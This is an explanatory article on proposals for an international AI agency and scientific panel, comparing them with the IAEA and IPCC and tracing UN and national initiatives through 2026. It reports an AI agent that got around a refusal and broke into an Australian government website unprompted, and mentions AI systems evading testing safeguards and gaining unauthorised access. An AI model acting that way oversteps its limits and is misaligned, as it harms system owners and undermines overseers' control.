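# An International Artificial Intelligence Agency and an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel: Proposals, Disputes and Obstacles

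## What international agencies and scientific panels do

An international agency for artificial intelligence (AI) would be a permanent organisation through which governments set common rules for the technology, spread its benefits or check how companies and states develop it. An international scientific panel on AI would have the narrower job of assessing the evidence and reporting it to governments. In September 2023 the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, together with the Doha Forum and the Global Institute for Strategic Research, proposed one of each, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Neither body exists under its proposed name, but governments have since set up others that do parts of the work.

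### Agencies, panels and their parts

The members of an intergovernmental organisation are states. A founding document, usually a treaty, sets out its mandate, the tasks those states have agreed to give it. All the members normally meet in an assembly about once a year, and a smaller governing board or council takes decisions in between. A permanent staff, called the secretariat, carries out those decisions. The members fund the organisation, and a government that stops paying can weaken it without changing its mandate.

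The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China and other countries founded in Shanghai in 2026, has a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat that implements them, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Other arrangements are looser. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, uses "international institution" for formal organisations such as the World Trade Organization, small treaty offices such as the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, and informal groups such as the G7 and G20. So a politician who calls for "an international AI body" may want an organisation with inspectors or only a regular meeting.

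An agency's staff carry out its mandate, which may include writing standards, running assistance programmes or inspecting sites. A panel's experts collect research findings, judge how certain they are and report them to governments, which then decide what to do. A government that joins a panel contributes some money and experts' time, and the panel may sometimes report findings that the government doesn't welcome. Joining an agency with inspectors can mean opening laboratories, records and equipment that a state or a company would rather keep private.

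### The IAEA and the IPCC

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and to keep nuclear technology out of weapons programmes. It has its own treaty, separate from the UN Charter, but reports to both the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Wikipedia's *Member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency* counts 181 members as of December 2025. Under the IAEA's Statute, the General Conference of all members admits new states on the recommendation of the Board of Governors, and both must find a state able and willing to carry out its obligations. The Board oversees operations between conferences. Noah Mayhew's *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, published by VCDNP, traces disputes over Board seats that began before the agency opened. As of September 2026, 12 members belong to none of the regional groups from which the Board draws its seats. The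 agency's staff help countries to use nuclear technology and, under agreements with states, inspect nuclear material. They cannot stop an attack or force a government to comply. In a statement to the Board in March 2026, with several countries in the Middle East under attack, the director general recalled past resolutions against strikes on nuclear facilities and asked all parties for restraint. Another statement, in June 2026, described the harm that the conflict had done to nuclear safeguards, the system of accounts and inspections.

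The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give governments regular assessments of climate science. Any member of the UN or the WMO may join, and 195 countries have. Their representatives meet at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the work programme and the outline of each report, according to the IPCC's website. Hundreds of volunteer scientists then write the reports, thousands more review them, and governments approve the result. According to its fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), the panel assesses published literature and does no research of its own. Its authors attach a defined degree of certainty to each finding. They may set out what different policies would imply, but they do not tell policymakers which to choose. Members can also leave the panel, and on 7 January 2026 the United States announced its withdrawal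 from 66 international organisations, including the IPCC (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*). For UN bodies, the presidential memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

Both bodies developed gradually. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, four years after its founding. It took on a leading role against the spread of nuclear weapons only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained stronger verification powers in 1997. The IPCC followed almost two decades of international scientific assessments. *International AI Institutions* reports both histories as objections to copying the models for AI, since a body that needed forty years to mature might not be ready until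 long after the systems it was meant to govern had appeared. The histories can also be read more hopefully, as evidence that governments can found a weak institution first and strengthen it once they see the need.

### Why frontier AI crosses borders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The same model can draft a contract, write software or help with a laboratory protocol. It can also act as an "agent", carrying out long chains of actions on computers with little supervision. Rules for a single use, such as medical devices or cars, therefore cover only part of what such a model can do.

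*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, points out that a handful of countries develop the advanced models and chips, but borders do little to contain access to many of the models. This mismatch makes governing AI an international problem. Someone on another continent can use a model over the internet, or download one whose developer has released it, and the effects may be felt in a third country whose government had no say in how the developer tested the model.

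On 18 June 2026, an agent built by the American company OpenAI got into the infrastructure behind an Australian government website that hosts public statistics on health spending. The agent had asked for information, been refused, and found a way around the refusal. Nobody had told it to, according to the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that Australia's security agencies did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, by email to a department's generic address, and officials were not confident that they understood what the agent had done until the company briefed them later that month. The damage was slight because the data were aggregate figures with no personal information. But the government went nearly three months without knowing that a foreign company's software had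 broken into one of its systems, and it relied on that company for both the news and the explanation.

If a rich country with capable security services depends on the developer for an explanation, poorer countries are in a weaker position. Unequal access begins with chips and advanced models. A country with neither gets frontier AI on terms set by foreign companies and governments, and will struggle to test what it gets. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the same complaint in November, saying that countries are unequally able to deal with AI's dangers and that those exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it. International governance has focused less on AI's benefits than on its dangers. The Carnegie paper suggests that one reason is that prominent initiatives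 include too few policymakers from the Global South, where discussion has centred more on what AI could do for development.

### Seven jobs for an international AI body

People who agree that AI needs an international body often have different bodies in mind. *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven models according to what each institution would do.

| Model | What such a body does | An existing organisation |
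|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Establishes what experts know and how sure they are | IPCC |
| Political norm-setting | Gives governments a forum in which to agree on a response, often a non-binding one | G20 |
| Policy coordination | Aligns national rules and helps countries to apply them | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Enforcement | Prevents dangerous production or use through bans, licences, monitoring and inspections | IAEA, through its safeguards department |
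| Emergency response | Watches for weaknesses, warns of incidents and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board |
| Joint research | Pools money, equipment and scientists for a common project | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Sharing of benefits | Brings a technology to people and countries that lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance |

The idea of copying the IPCC for AI predates the 2023 proposal. France and Canada planned an Intergovernmental Panel on AI in 2018, and their plan became the Global Partnership on AI, a forum with ties to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich economies. Critics doubt that the science is ready. The researcher Huw Roberts points out that experts agree much less about some AI risks than climate scientists did about climate risks. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that climate researchers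 have rich data and well-understood mechanisms, while those who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need, a problem that time alone will not solve.

Norm-setting and policy coordination are easy to confuse, and two proposals in the review share a name. Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith want an International AI Organisation that would begin as an informal forum with non-binding standards. Robert Trager and colleagues want an International AI Organization that would certify whether a country's own regulators meet an international standard. Countries that failed would face trade barriers, as would products whose supply chains include AI from those countries. Governments would find the forum far easier to join, but also easier to ignore. A wide membership also tends to slow agreement and limit it to what the most reluctant member will accept, while a narrow one leaves out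 governments whose cooperation the others may need, especially China.

The most ambitious proposals concern enforcement. In 2023 Sam Altman and two fellow founders of OpenAI proposed an authority that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, would have an agency enforce a shorter list of prohibitions, mainly on weapons without meaningful human control and on systems that people might be unable to contain. Bill Drexel and Michael Depp doubt that governments would ever agree to such close oversight, even if it worked technically. The IAEA's strength depends on supporting treaties and on states' incentives to take part, so an AI agency modelled on it would be much weaker without them.

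The remaining institutional models have fewer proposals and fewer critics. An emergency body deals with a system that is already in use, which may be too late if the system spreads faster than governments can confer. A joint laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies whose AI models most need them, and its own models might leak. Programmes that share benefits carry a similar risk, because a model that helps a hospital may also help an attacker. One response is to attach conditions to sharing. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager describe a bargain in which the leader in AI shares the technology with countries too far behind to catch up, and those countries stop trying to compete in return. This arrangement would combine two of the seven jobs, sharing the technology and checking compliance.

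The IAEA already combines several of these functions. It carries out inspections, and the review also cites it as an example of a regulatory institution, its 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents as a model for emergency warnings, and its nuclear fuel bank as a case of sharing a benefit on conditions. "An IAEA for AI" can therefore mean four different things. A government might welcome an AI equivalent of the fuel bank but refuse inspections, and evidence that inspections would fail is only weak evidence about whether a warning system would work.

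### Where things stand in December 2026

The United Nations has made the most progress on science and discussion. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the steps: in 2023, an expert advisory body; in 2024, the Global Digital Compact, in which all 193 member states committed to more cooperation on AI; and in August 2025, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every government, along with a group of 40 experts called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Both are at work, but neither carries out inspections.

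Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, among them China, Russia, Brazil and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and was still preparing to become fully operational, and China had been the first member to approve the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). China describes WAICO's work as forming practical partnerships and helping countries of the Global South build their own capacity. Under the seven models, this is mostly benefit-sharing, with some norm-setting.

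An agency to set worldwide standards for frontier AI and check compliance is still only a proposal. The most prominent recent call for one is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Norway and Finland launched in September. It asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI passes certain capability thresholds. The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who made the OpenAI breach public the same week, and the president of Kazakhstan, which is also a founding member of WAICO. No American or Chinese leader signed. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who said at a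 Security Council meeting that week that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General Guterres asked governments to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI's risks, with credible, independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Two days later, a General Assembly committee voted on a far milder draft resolution, which endorsed the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian uses of AI. The draft passed with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The president of the European Commission had signed the leaders' call two months earlier,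 so opposition to the draft need not mean opposition to a new institution.

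## The 2023 proposal for an agency and a panel

The leaders' call of September 2026 returned to an idea that first drew wide attention in the spring of 2023. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence (AI far beyond even human-level general ability). Their proposed authority would oversee only projects above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power. Companies and open-source developers below the threshold would need no licence and face no audit, and each country would still decide for itself what an AI may say. They thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make this oversight practical. Companies could first adopt some of the future rules voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

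Three weeks later, in a press briefing transcribed as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, Guterres spoke in favour of an agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the nuclear agency's expertise and its having some regulatory functions, "even if limited", but added that only member states could create an equivalent for AI. He also thought that parts of the field moved so fast that norms set today would probably be out of date tomorrow, and for those parts he preferred codes of conduct and other non-binding rules.

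In July the Security Council held its first debate on AI. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the IPCC as possible models. Those organisations do very different work, so his support for a new body was not necessarily support for one with inspectors. He promised an advisory board to study the options and pointed to the Summit of the Future, due in September 2024, as the occasion for decisions.

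The Stimson Center published its *Future of International Cooperation Report 2023* that September, a year before the summit. Richard Ponzio, Nudhara Yusuf, Freddie Mallinson and Mohammed Shahrukh wrote it partly to contribute ideas to the negotiations on a Pact for the Future and a Global Digital Compact. One of its two main chapters covers peacebuilding, and the other covers AI and cyber-governance. Yusuf was the lead author of the AI chapter, according to *Prospects for Global Governance to Harness AI for Humanity*, by Ponzio, Yusuf and Al Baker. That chapter recommends a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, a plan to use the Compact to link the technology targets in the UN's development goals, and a global regulatory framework for AI. The framework would include an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IA2) and an Intergovernmental Cyber and AI Panel (ICAIP). The report describes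 both bodies on a single page, with three paragraphs on the agency and one on the panel.

### The framework and its principles

The proposal identified two obstacles to better regulation. The first was that countries had no common baseline. In 2023 the United States relied on voluntary guidelines, the European Union and China were adopting legislation, and Britain and Singapore preferred to regulate uses of the technology instead of the technology itself. The second was that regulators knew far less than the companies they were supposed to oversee.

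The framework would have three tasks. It would commit governments to a core set of principles. It would establish safeguards, with monitoring, reporting and audits, to protect human rights and correct market failures, here meaning the harms companies impose on others as they race for dominance. It would also help countries use AI for goals they have already agreed on, such as reducing poverty and limiting climate change, with training and support so that poorer countries can take part.

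In 2023, companies were starting to watermark AI-generated content, build evaluation tools and test models before release. The Stimson Center paper argued that these safeguards were insufficient because they left responsibility with the companies. It called for safeguards covering a system's whole life, from data collection to final use, and especially use by states.

The 2023 proposal gives two reasons for putting principles before detailed rules. National approaches were already diverging and would probably diverge further as more countries began to regulate, and nobody knew which risks the next models would bring. The proposal compares this approach with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose general principles people still apply to new problems. It draws its principles of safety, sustainability and inclusion from 11 existing sets of guidelines.

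Safety covers two kinds of danger. Biased answers from chatbots and accidental injuries caused by machines resemble the failures of older products, and the authors thought governments could adapt familiar tools such as liability and licensing to them. They worried more about deliberate misuse and autonomous, general systems whose failure could harm whole societies or, at the extreme, cause human extinction.

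In the proposal, sustainability mainly concerns whether the rules will last. The proposal cites a six- to twenty-fold increase in the capabilities of frontier models every year. The figure comes from testimony to the US Senate by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who multiplied three trends: the number of chips used for training (growing two to five times a year), their speed (doubling every one to two years) and the efficiency of training methods (roughly doubling every year). The figure therefore measures the inputs to training, and twenty times the input need not make a model twenty times as capable. The argument still holds, because even at the lower rate the inputs grow 36-fold in two years, and a standard with a fixed threshold would soon apply to models that its drafters never had in mind. The rules would also have to outlast political quarrels. The proposal warns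 that the United States and China might turn away from common rules and act alone, and the American statements of September 2026 suggest that this concern was justified.

The proposal based its case for inclusion on the fact that a few companies profit from AI while everyone shares the risks. It called for the Global South to help negotiate the framework from the start, and cited the Security Council, where a few states hold the decisive power and also control any attempt at reform. Inclusion would also require companies to disclose the objectives, risks and safety measures of their products.

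### The agency's five functions

The 2023 proposal lists the agency's functions in one sentence and gives no job descriptions, so that sentence is the only guide to what its staff would do each day.

The agency would "improve visibility, advocacy, and resource mobilization" for AI regulation, which in practice means campaigning and fundraising. Staff might brief ministers who have never had to think about frontier models, or persuade wealthier governments and foundations to pay for testers in a country that cannot afford them.

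The agency would also provide "thought leadership" on AI initiatives in the General Assembly and the Security Council. Diplomats often negotiate technical texts without technical staff. The agency's advisers could tell them, for instance, whether a proposed definition of an autonomous weapon would cover systems that armies already use, or whether any known test could detect a breach of a draft rule.

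The third function most resembles the IAEA's inspections. Staff would monitor, evaluate and report on the AI industry's safeguards, measured against the international framework. They might collect companies' safety reports, check them against the agreed standard, arrange audits and publish the results. The 2023 text uses weaker verbs than OpenAI's founders did. It gives staff no express power to inspect systems, require audits or restrict deployment, even though it refers elsewhere to the agency as "regulating technology".

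The agency would also coordinate governments and regional bodies so that more countries benefit from AI. For example, a health ministry that wants software to read X-rays could learn from the agency's staff which neighbouring countries have tried it and whether it worked on patients there. The IAEA gives similar help with nuclear technology in medicine and farming.

Finally, staff would work across the many existing AI governance initiatives and share lessons among them. They could keep a register of national laws, compare their effects and warn a country about to copy a rule that had failed elsewhere.

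A modest secretariat could begin on four of these functions as soon as it had money and experts. Monitoring would also need an agreed standard to measure companies against and information from the companies themselves. Of the seven jobs that *International AI Institutions* distinguishes, the agency would mostly coordinate policy and share benefits, with some norm-setting and mild enforcement.

### The panel, and its cyber half

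The proposal includes a panel because the agency, like governments, would know less about AI than the companies. The panel's members would be leading research scientists, including some who have warned of AI's dangers, and innovators from industry, including private owners of information infrastructure. They would produce comprehensive reports on new developments and answer policymakers' technical questions quickly. The Stimson Center proposal would also have the panel settle finer technical points about autonomous weapons. It suggests that the UN's upcoming advisory board could work out how to set up the panel.

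The 2023 proposal names the IPCC as the model for its panel, but the two differ in important ways. The proposal calls the panel "intergovernmental" but fills it with scientists and business people, and gives governments no stated part in its conclusions, whereas governments must approve the IPCC's reports. It also doesn't address conflicts of interest, which matter when a member's employer makes the product under review. Unlike the IPCC, the panel would give quick answers, which is probably sensible. The IPCC's rounds of drafting, review and approval suit a subject whose basic findings change slowly, but a minister who has to decide this month whether to allow a new model in schools cannot wait for them.

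The proposal uses "cybertech" to mean digital technologies that lack AI's ability to learn for itself, such as blockchain, quantum computing and the security of cloud services and connected devices. According to the proposal, both cybertech and AI process large amounts of data, advance quickly, spread false information, displace workers and carry risks that are hard to foresee. Governments had more experience with the older technologies. Between 2004 and 2021 the UN convened six groups of governmental experts, who agreed that international law applies to what states do in cyberspace and wrote 11 non-binding norms of responsible behaviour. A panel covering both cybertech and AI could build on that work.

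Combining cyber and AI in one panel also has a practical justification, which has grown stronger since 2023. When OpenAI's agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, investigators needed to understand both the agent's behaviour and the site's security. But a panel that also has to report on blockchain and quantum computing will have less time for frontier AI, and the proposal does not specify how the panel should divide its attention. It also does not explain why the panel has "cyber" in its name while the agency doesn't.

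### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The authors acknowledge the limits of their model. The IAEA monitors physical material that gives off radiation, in facilities where inspectors can install cameras and sensors. If someone blocks the equipment, the inspectors usually find out and can treat the blocking as a warning. AI has no such clear physical marker. A developer who ignores the agreed principles may leave nothing for a distant observer to notice, so a country with no visible violations could be complying or hiding them. Guterres had made a similar point in July, when he told the Security Council that AI tools can move around the world "leaving very little trace".

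The OpenAI founders' suggestion of tracking computing power and energy use partly answers the sceptics, since large data centres are physical and use a lot of electricity. The Stimson text does not take up this suggestion, and so perhaps concedes more to the sceptics than it needed to, at least on the training of the largest models. Inspectors who tracked chips would learn much less about small models, or about what people do with copies of finished ones.

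The comparison is also weaker on aims, since the authors acknowledge that non-proliferation involves "much more gray area and debate" in AI. For example, they want poorer countries to gain access to AI but offer no way of deciding which systems would be too dangerous to share.

The proposal also describes a "black-box problem": people can see what goes into an AI model and what comes out, but do not fully understand how it gets from one to the other. Unlike an inspector counting nuclear material, who knows what is being counted, someone who tests an AI model learns how it behaved in the test and has to judge how far the result will hold elsewhere. Under the proposal, the panel's experts would give the agency technical support. This would help the agency understand its evidence but would not give it any right to collect more.

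### What the text leaves undecided

A single page could not settle how an international organisation would work, and the authors left most of the design to later negotiation.

| Question | What the 2023 text provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A meaningful role for the Global South in negotiating the framework | Who may join, and whether the agency could work without the United States or China |
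| Voting | Nothing | Whether the agency has a board, who sits on it and whether anyone has a veto |
| Budget | Raising resources is one of the agency's functions | How much it needs, and whether members must pay |
| Legal basis | The IAEA as a model, and a framework still to be negotiated | Whether the agency rests on a treaty or on a UN resolution |
| Access to companies | Audits, and reports by companies on risks and safety measures | Whether staff may enter premises, examine unreleased models or demand answers |
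| Penalties | A ban or suspension for AI that breaks international human rights law | Who orders it, and what happens if a company or government refuses |

The legal basis matters most, because access and penalties depend on it. IAEA inspectors can enter a facility because a state has agreed to let them in. The 2023 proposal's example of successful reform is the UN's 2005 World Summit, after which General Assembly resolutions created the Human Rights Council and the Peacebuilding Commission. A similar resolution could set up an office with staff and a mandate, but it could not oblige a private company to open its laboratories.

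The proposal leaves another gap on military AI. The agency would monitor the safeguards of the AI "industry", and a separate treaty would cover autonomous weapons, but the framework is also supposed to apply to states' own use of AI. It is unclear whether the agency could examine a model that a company had adapted for an army.

Leaving these matters open has some merit, because governments may find it easier to endorse a purpose than a voting formula, and in 2023 hardly any of them had a settled policy on frontier AI. But it also means that "an agency modelled on the IAEA" could be anything from a small advisory office to an inspectorate. The proposal did rule out a small office, arguing that it might lack the agility, capacity and authority needed to coordinate. It attributed the idea of such an office, a UN "Office of AI", to Guterres, although in the transcript of the June briefing he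 speaks of an agency.

### A company breaches the standard

Suppose governments have agreed on a standard requiring companies to test each frontier model's ability to break into computer systems, and publish the results, before releasing the model. A company in a large member state releases a model without doing so. Outside researchers soon find that the model is good at planning intrusions.

The agency's monitoring staff could compare the company's published documents with the standard and see that the test is missing. They could run the test themselves, since the model is on sale to anyone. They could also ask for the company's internal records, but the company could decline because the 2023 text does not require it to answer. They could then publish a finding that the company had breached the standard.

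Their colleagues who work as advisers at the UN could brief the General Assembly and the Security Council on that finding, although the company's home country may have a veto in the Council. Those who work with national regulators could send them the test results, and a country with its own AI law might fine the company or keep the model off its market. The development staff could warn any ministry that had built the model into a public service and help it find a replacement. Publicity might put further pressure on the company if it sells to governments and cares about its reputation.

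If none of this works, the agency has no further options. It cannot order the company to withdraw the model, impose a fine or cut off its supply of chips. The authority that OpenAI's founders described could have restricted the release beforehand. So could a licensing body, and Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed extending a system of standards, licensing and liability to the global level. Under the Stimson plan, any further action depends on national governments, especially that of the country where the company is based. Even that government could do little if users had already downloaded the model, because nobody can recall all the copies.

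The agency would be weaker still if the company had kept the model for its own use, because there would be no public product to test and no outside researchers to raise the alarm. The agency also could not count on prompt notice of an intrusion like the one in Australia. The disclosures requested from companies in the Stimson proposal cover the risks and safety measures of their products, but do not mention incident reporting.

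### What Stimson proposed later

Stimson and its partners promoted the two bodies over the following months, including in discussions at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2023 and the Doha Forum in December. In an April 2024 article for Diplomatic Courier, Mubarak Al-Kuwari of the Doha Forum, Richard Ponzio of Stimson and Sultan Barakat of the Global Institute for Strategic Research again called for both. They expected "pushback" from governments and others, and wanted the agency's design to reflect any relevant recommendations from the UN's advisory body. Their summary of the agency's work still included monitoring companies but left out spreading AI's benefits.

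That function became more prominent a few months later in the Stimson Center's *Future of International Cooperation Report 2024* (2024), published in September. The report kept the agency and included a diagram headed "Operationalizing the IA2 for Development", which is in the chapter on global development and not in the one on peace and security, where readers might look for an equivalent of the IAEA. In the list of abbreviations, the ICAIP has been replaced by an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the name that the General Assembly gave 11 months later to the panel it created. Stimson seems to have exchanged its own panel for the UN's and dropped "cyber" from the title. But the High-level Advisory Body, whose final report also appeared that September, advised against creating an agency for the time being.

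By April 2025 the Stimson Center was working on a different question. Its policy brief *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (2025) connects the Global Digital Compact with the Declaration on Future Generations, which governments had adopted at the same summit. The brief proposes a Global AI Foresight Network and an Earth Stewardship Initiative, and emphasises partnerships between governments and other groups. The Global Challenges Foundation, which paid for the brief, mentions both proposals in its summary but neither the agency nor the ICAIP. The omission is weak evidence that Stimson had abandoned the agency, but the network and the initiative both sound much easier to start than an organisation with the power to monitor companies.

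## The case for an agency that sets standards and inspects

The Stimson Center left access and penalties to later negotiation, but other advocates of an agency see those powers as the reason to have one. They argue that the gravest risks of AI cross borders, so no government can protect its people alone, and that the companies and states competing to build frontier AI all have reason to compromise on safety. They therefore want a permanent body that all sides can trust to check promises to maintain safety. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada, comes closest to making the whole argument.

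### Danger from other countries' AI

Cass-Beggs and colleagues focus on two kinds of disaster. People might use AI to make weapons, such as a new pathogen or software that disables critical infrastructure, or autonomous systems might escape their operators' control. A government acting alone may fail to protect its people from either, because a system it bans could still harm them if a neighbouring country allows it.

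Few governments dispute this. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) calls the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global". Its signatories add that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. That is a reason to cooperate but hardly an endorsement of a single powerful agency, since governments could also respond by sharing warnings or linking their national testing institutes. The case for inspectors depends on what happens when developers compete.

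### The race argument

Harris and Deb (2024) point out in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* that the heads of nearly all the major AI companies have asked for regulation. Yet market pressure pushes the same companies to release products faster than their rivals. For example, two companies may each have finished a model that would be safer after three more months of testing. If both wait, neither gains an advantage. If only one waits, it loses customers and investors to the other, and the public still gets a model without the extra testing. Each company therefore releases early, even if both companies' leaders would prefer to wait.

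Harris and Deb argue that a company can escape a strict law by moving elsewhere, or resist it by threatening to leave, and that governments can prevent this only by regulating together. In their main example, Sam Altman threatened in 2023 to withdraw OpenAI's products from Europe if the EU's AI Act required companies to disclose their use of copyrighted training material. Thierry Breton, an EU commissioner, dismissed the threat, and Altman backed down. The episode suggests that the EU's market is large enough for it to resist such threats alone, but a small country has much less bargaining power.

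Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes the United States and China as competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The winner might gain a strategic advantage that no rival could equal, so losing looks like a threat to national survival. A government that believes this will hesitate to slow its own companies for the sake of safety.

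The case for an agency depends mostly on the race to develop AGI. Without that race, national laws and voluntary codes might be enough, because developers would have no strong reason to break them. But the same rivalry makes an agency harder to create. A government that expects AGI to decide the balance of power would benefit greatly from restraining its rivals, but it could also lose a lot by letting foreign inspectors see its own work. Chatham House notes that people often cite this competition as a reason to oppose a slowdown.

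### From promises to inspections

Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that if developers and states tried to escape the race by all promising to test, each state would have a strong incentive to break the promise to gain an advantage. In their view, an agreement therefore has to be verifiable and enforceable.

Deterrence depends on both the chance of being caught and the size of the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that skipping a safety test is worth $2 billion to a company and the penalty is $5 billion. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $1 billion and the company gains by cheating. If they have a 60% chance, the expected penalty rises to $3 billion and the company does better to run the test. Strength in either inspection or penalties can make up for weakness in the other, but an agency that lacked one entirely would not deter anyone determined to cheat.

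Other developers may be willing to test their models if their rivals do the same, but they can't check whether their rivals do. An inspector's report could reassure them enough to wait for testing, even without the threat of a fine. Harris and Deb describe public appeals for regulation, which suggest that some companies are in this position, although a company may also ask for regulation to look responsible or to burden smaller competitors.

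In November 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Emmanuel Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. If each company decides for itself when testing is appropriate, an outsider could hardly prove that it had broken its word.

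Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) reports that more than 200 world leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts called in September 2025 for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". These are limits that no one who builds or uses AI may cross. The signatories wanted consensus by the end of 2026, but governments had not concluded such an agreement by the start of December.

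### Why a permanent body

The claim most open to challenge is that checking compliance requires a permanent international agency. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases under the two countries' 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, without an international inspectorate. The United States and China could in principle inspect each other's data centres in the same way. National institutes could also test models and exchange the results.

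An agency would still have some advantages. If two powers inspect only each other, everyone else has to rely on what those two choose to disclose, much as Australia relied on OpenAI for an account of the intrusion in June 2026. CIGI's proposed agency would license and audit developers directly in countries that have no qualified body of their own. A permanent staff could also revise the standards as new models appear, and would have more shared experience than a team assembled after an incident. A Chinese or American company might admit inspectors from a neutral organisation more readily than a rival government's officials, though it would still worry about protecting its secrets.

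Such an agency would help only if its inspectors could find what they are looking for. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that many of the necessary technologies need significant research before anyone can use them.

Altman, an early advocate of an inspectorate, has lately asked for less. At a closed-door lunch during the 2026 G7 summit, he called for a formal international forum that would establish accepted testing standards, analyse AI's capabilities and risks impartially, and help countries cooperate. Such a forum could set standards without having the right to test models itself. This account of his remarks comes from an OpenAI briefing summarised in ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*.

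### The leaders' call of September 2026

Five days before the call went out, Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, said in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that if the heads of three arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products, the authorities would have stepped in. Evan Hubinger, a researcher who leads a team at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development the week before. Støre was already in close contact with colleagues abroad.

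The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also cited warnings from leading scientists and executives that development might outpace people's ability to manage the risks. In the text published by the President of Finland, they made three requests, each to a different audience.

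Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. A company can commit to testing its own models but cannot require its rivals to do the same, so mandatory testing depends on governments passing laws.

Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Australia waited nearly three months to learn of the OpenAI intrusion. Shared reports might have shortened that wait, but only if the company had been required to tell a government promptly.

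UN members are asked to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds. Under this wording, the institution could enable verification by writing test methods and accrediting laboratories, without employing any inspectors. If a model proved able to design a dangerous virus, for example, governments would meet, but nobody would have to stop work in the meantime.

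The two initiators went a little further in their own remarks. In the Finnish-language press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), President Alexander Stubb encourages UN members to act so that the world has international bodies, in the plural, with these abilities. Støre adds that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them, a limit that the call itself does not include.

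Eleven of the 20 countries on the launch list are European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany, Spain and Moldova. The other nine are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Foreign ministers represented Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates.

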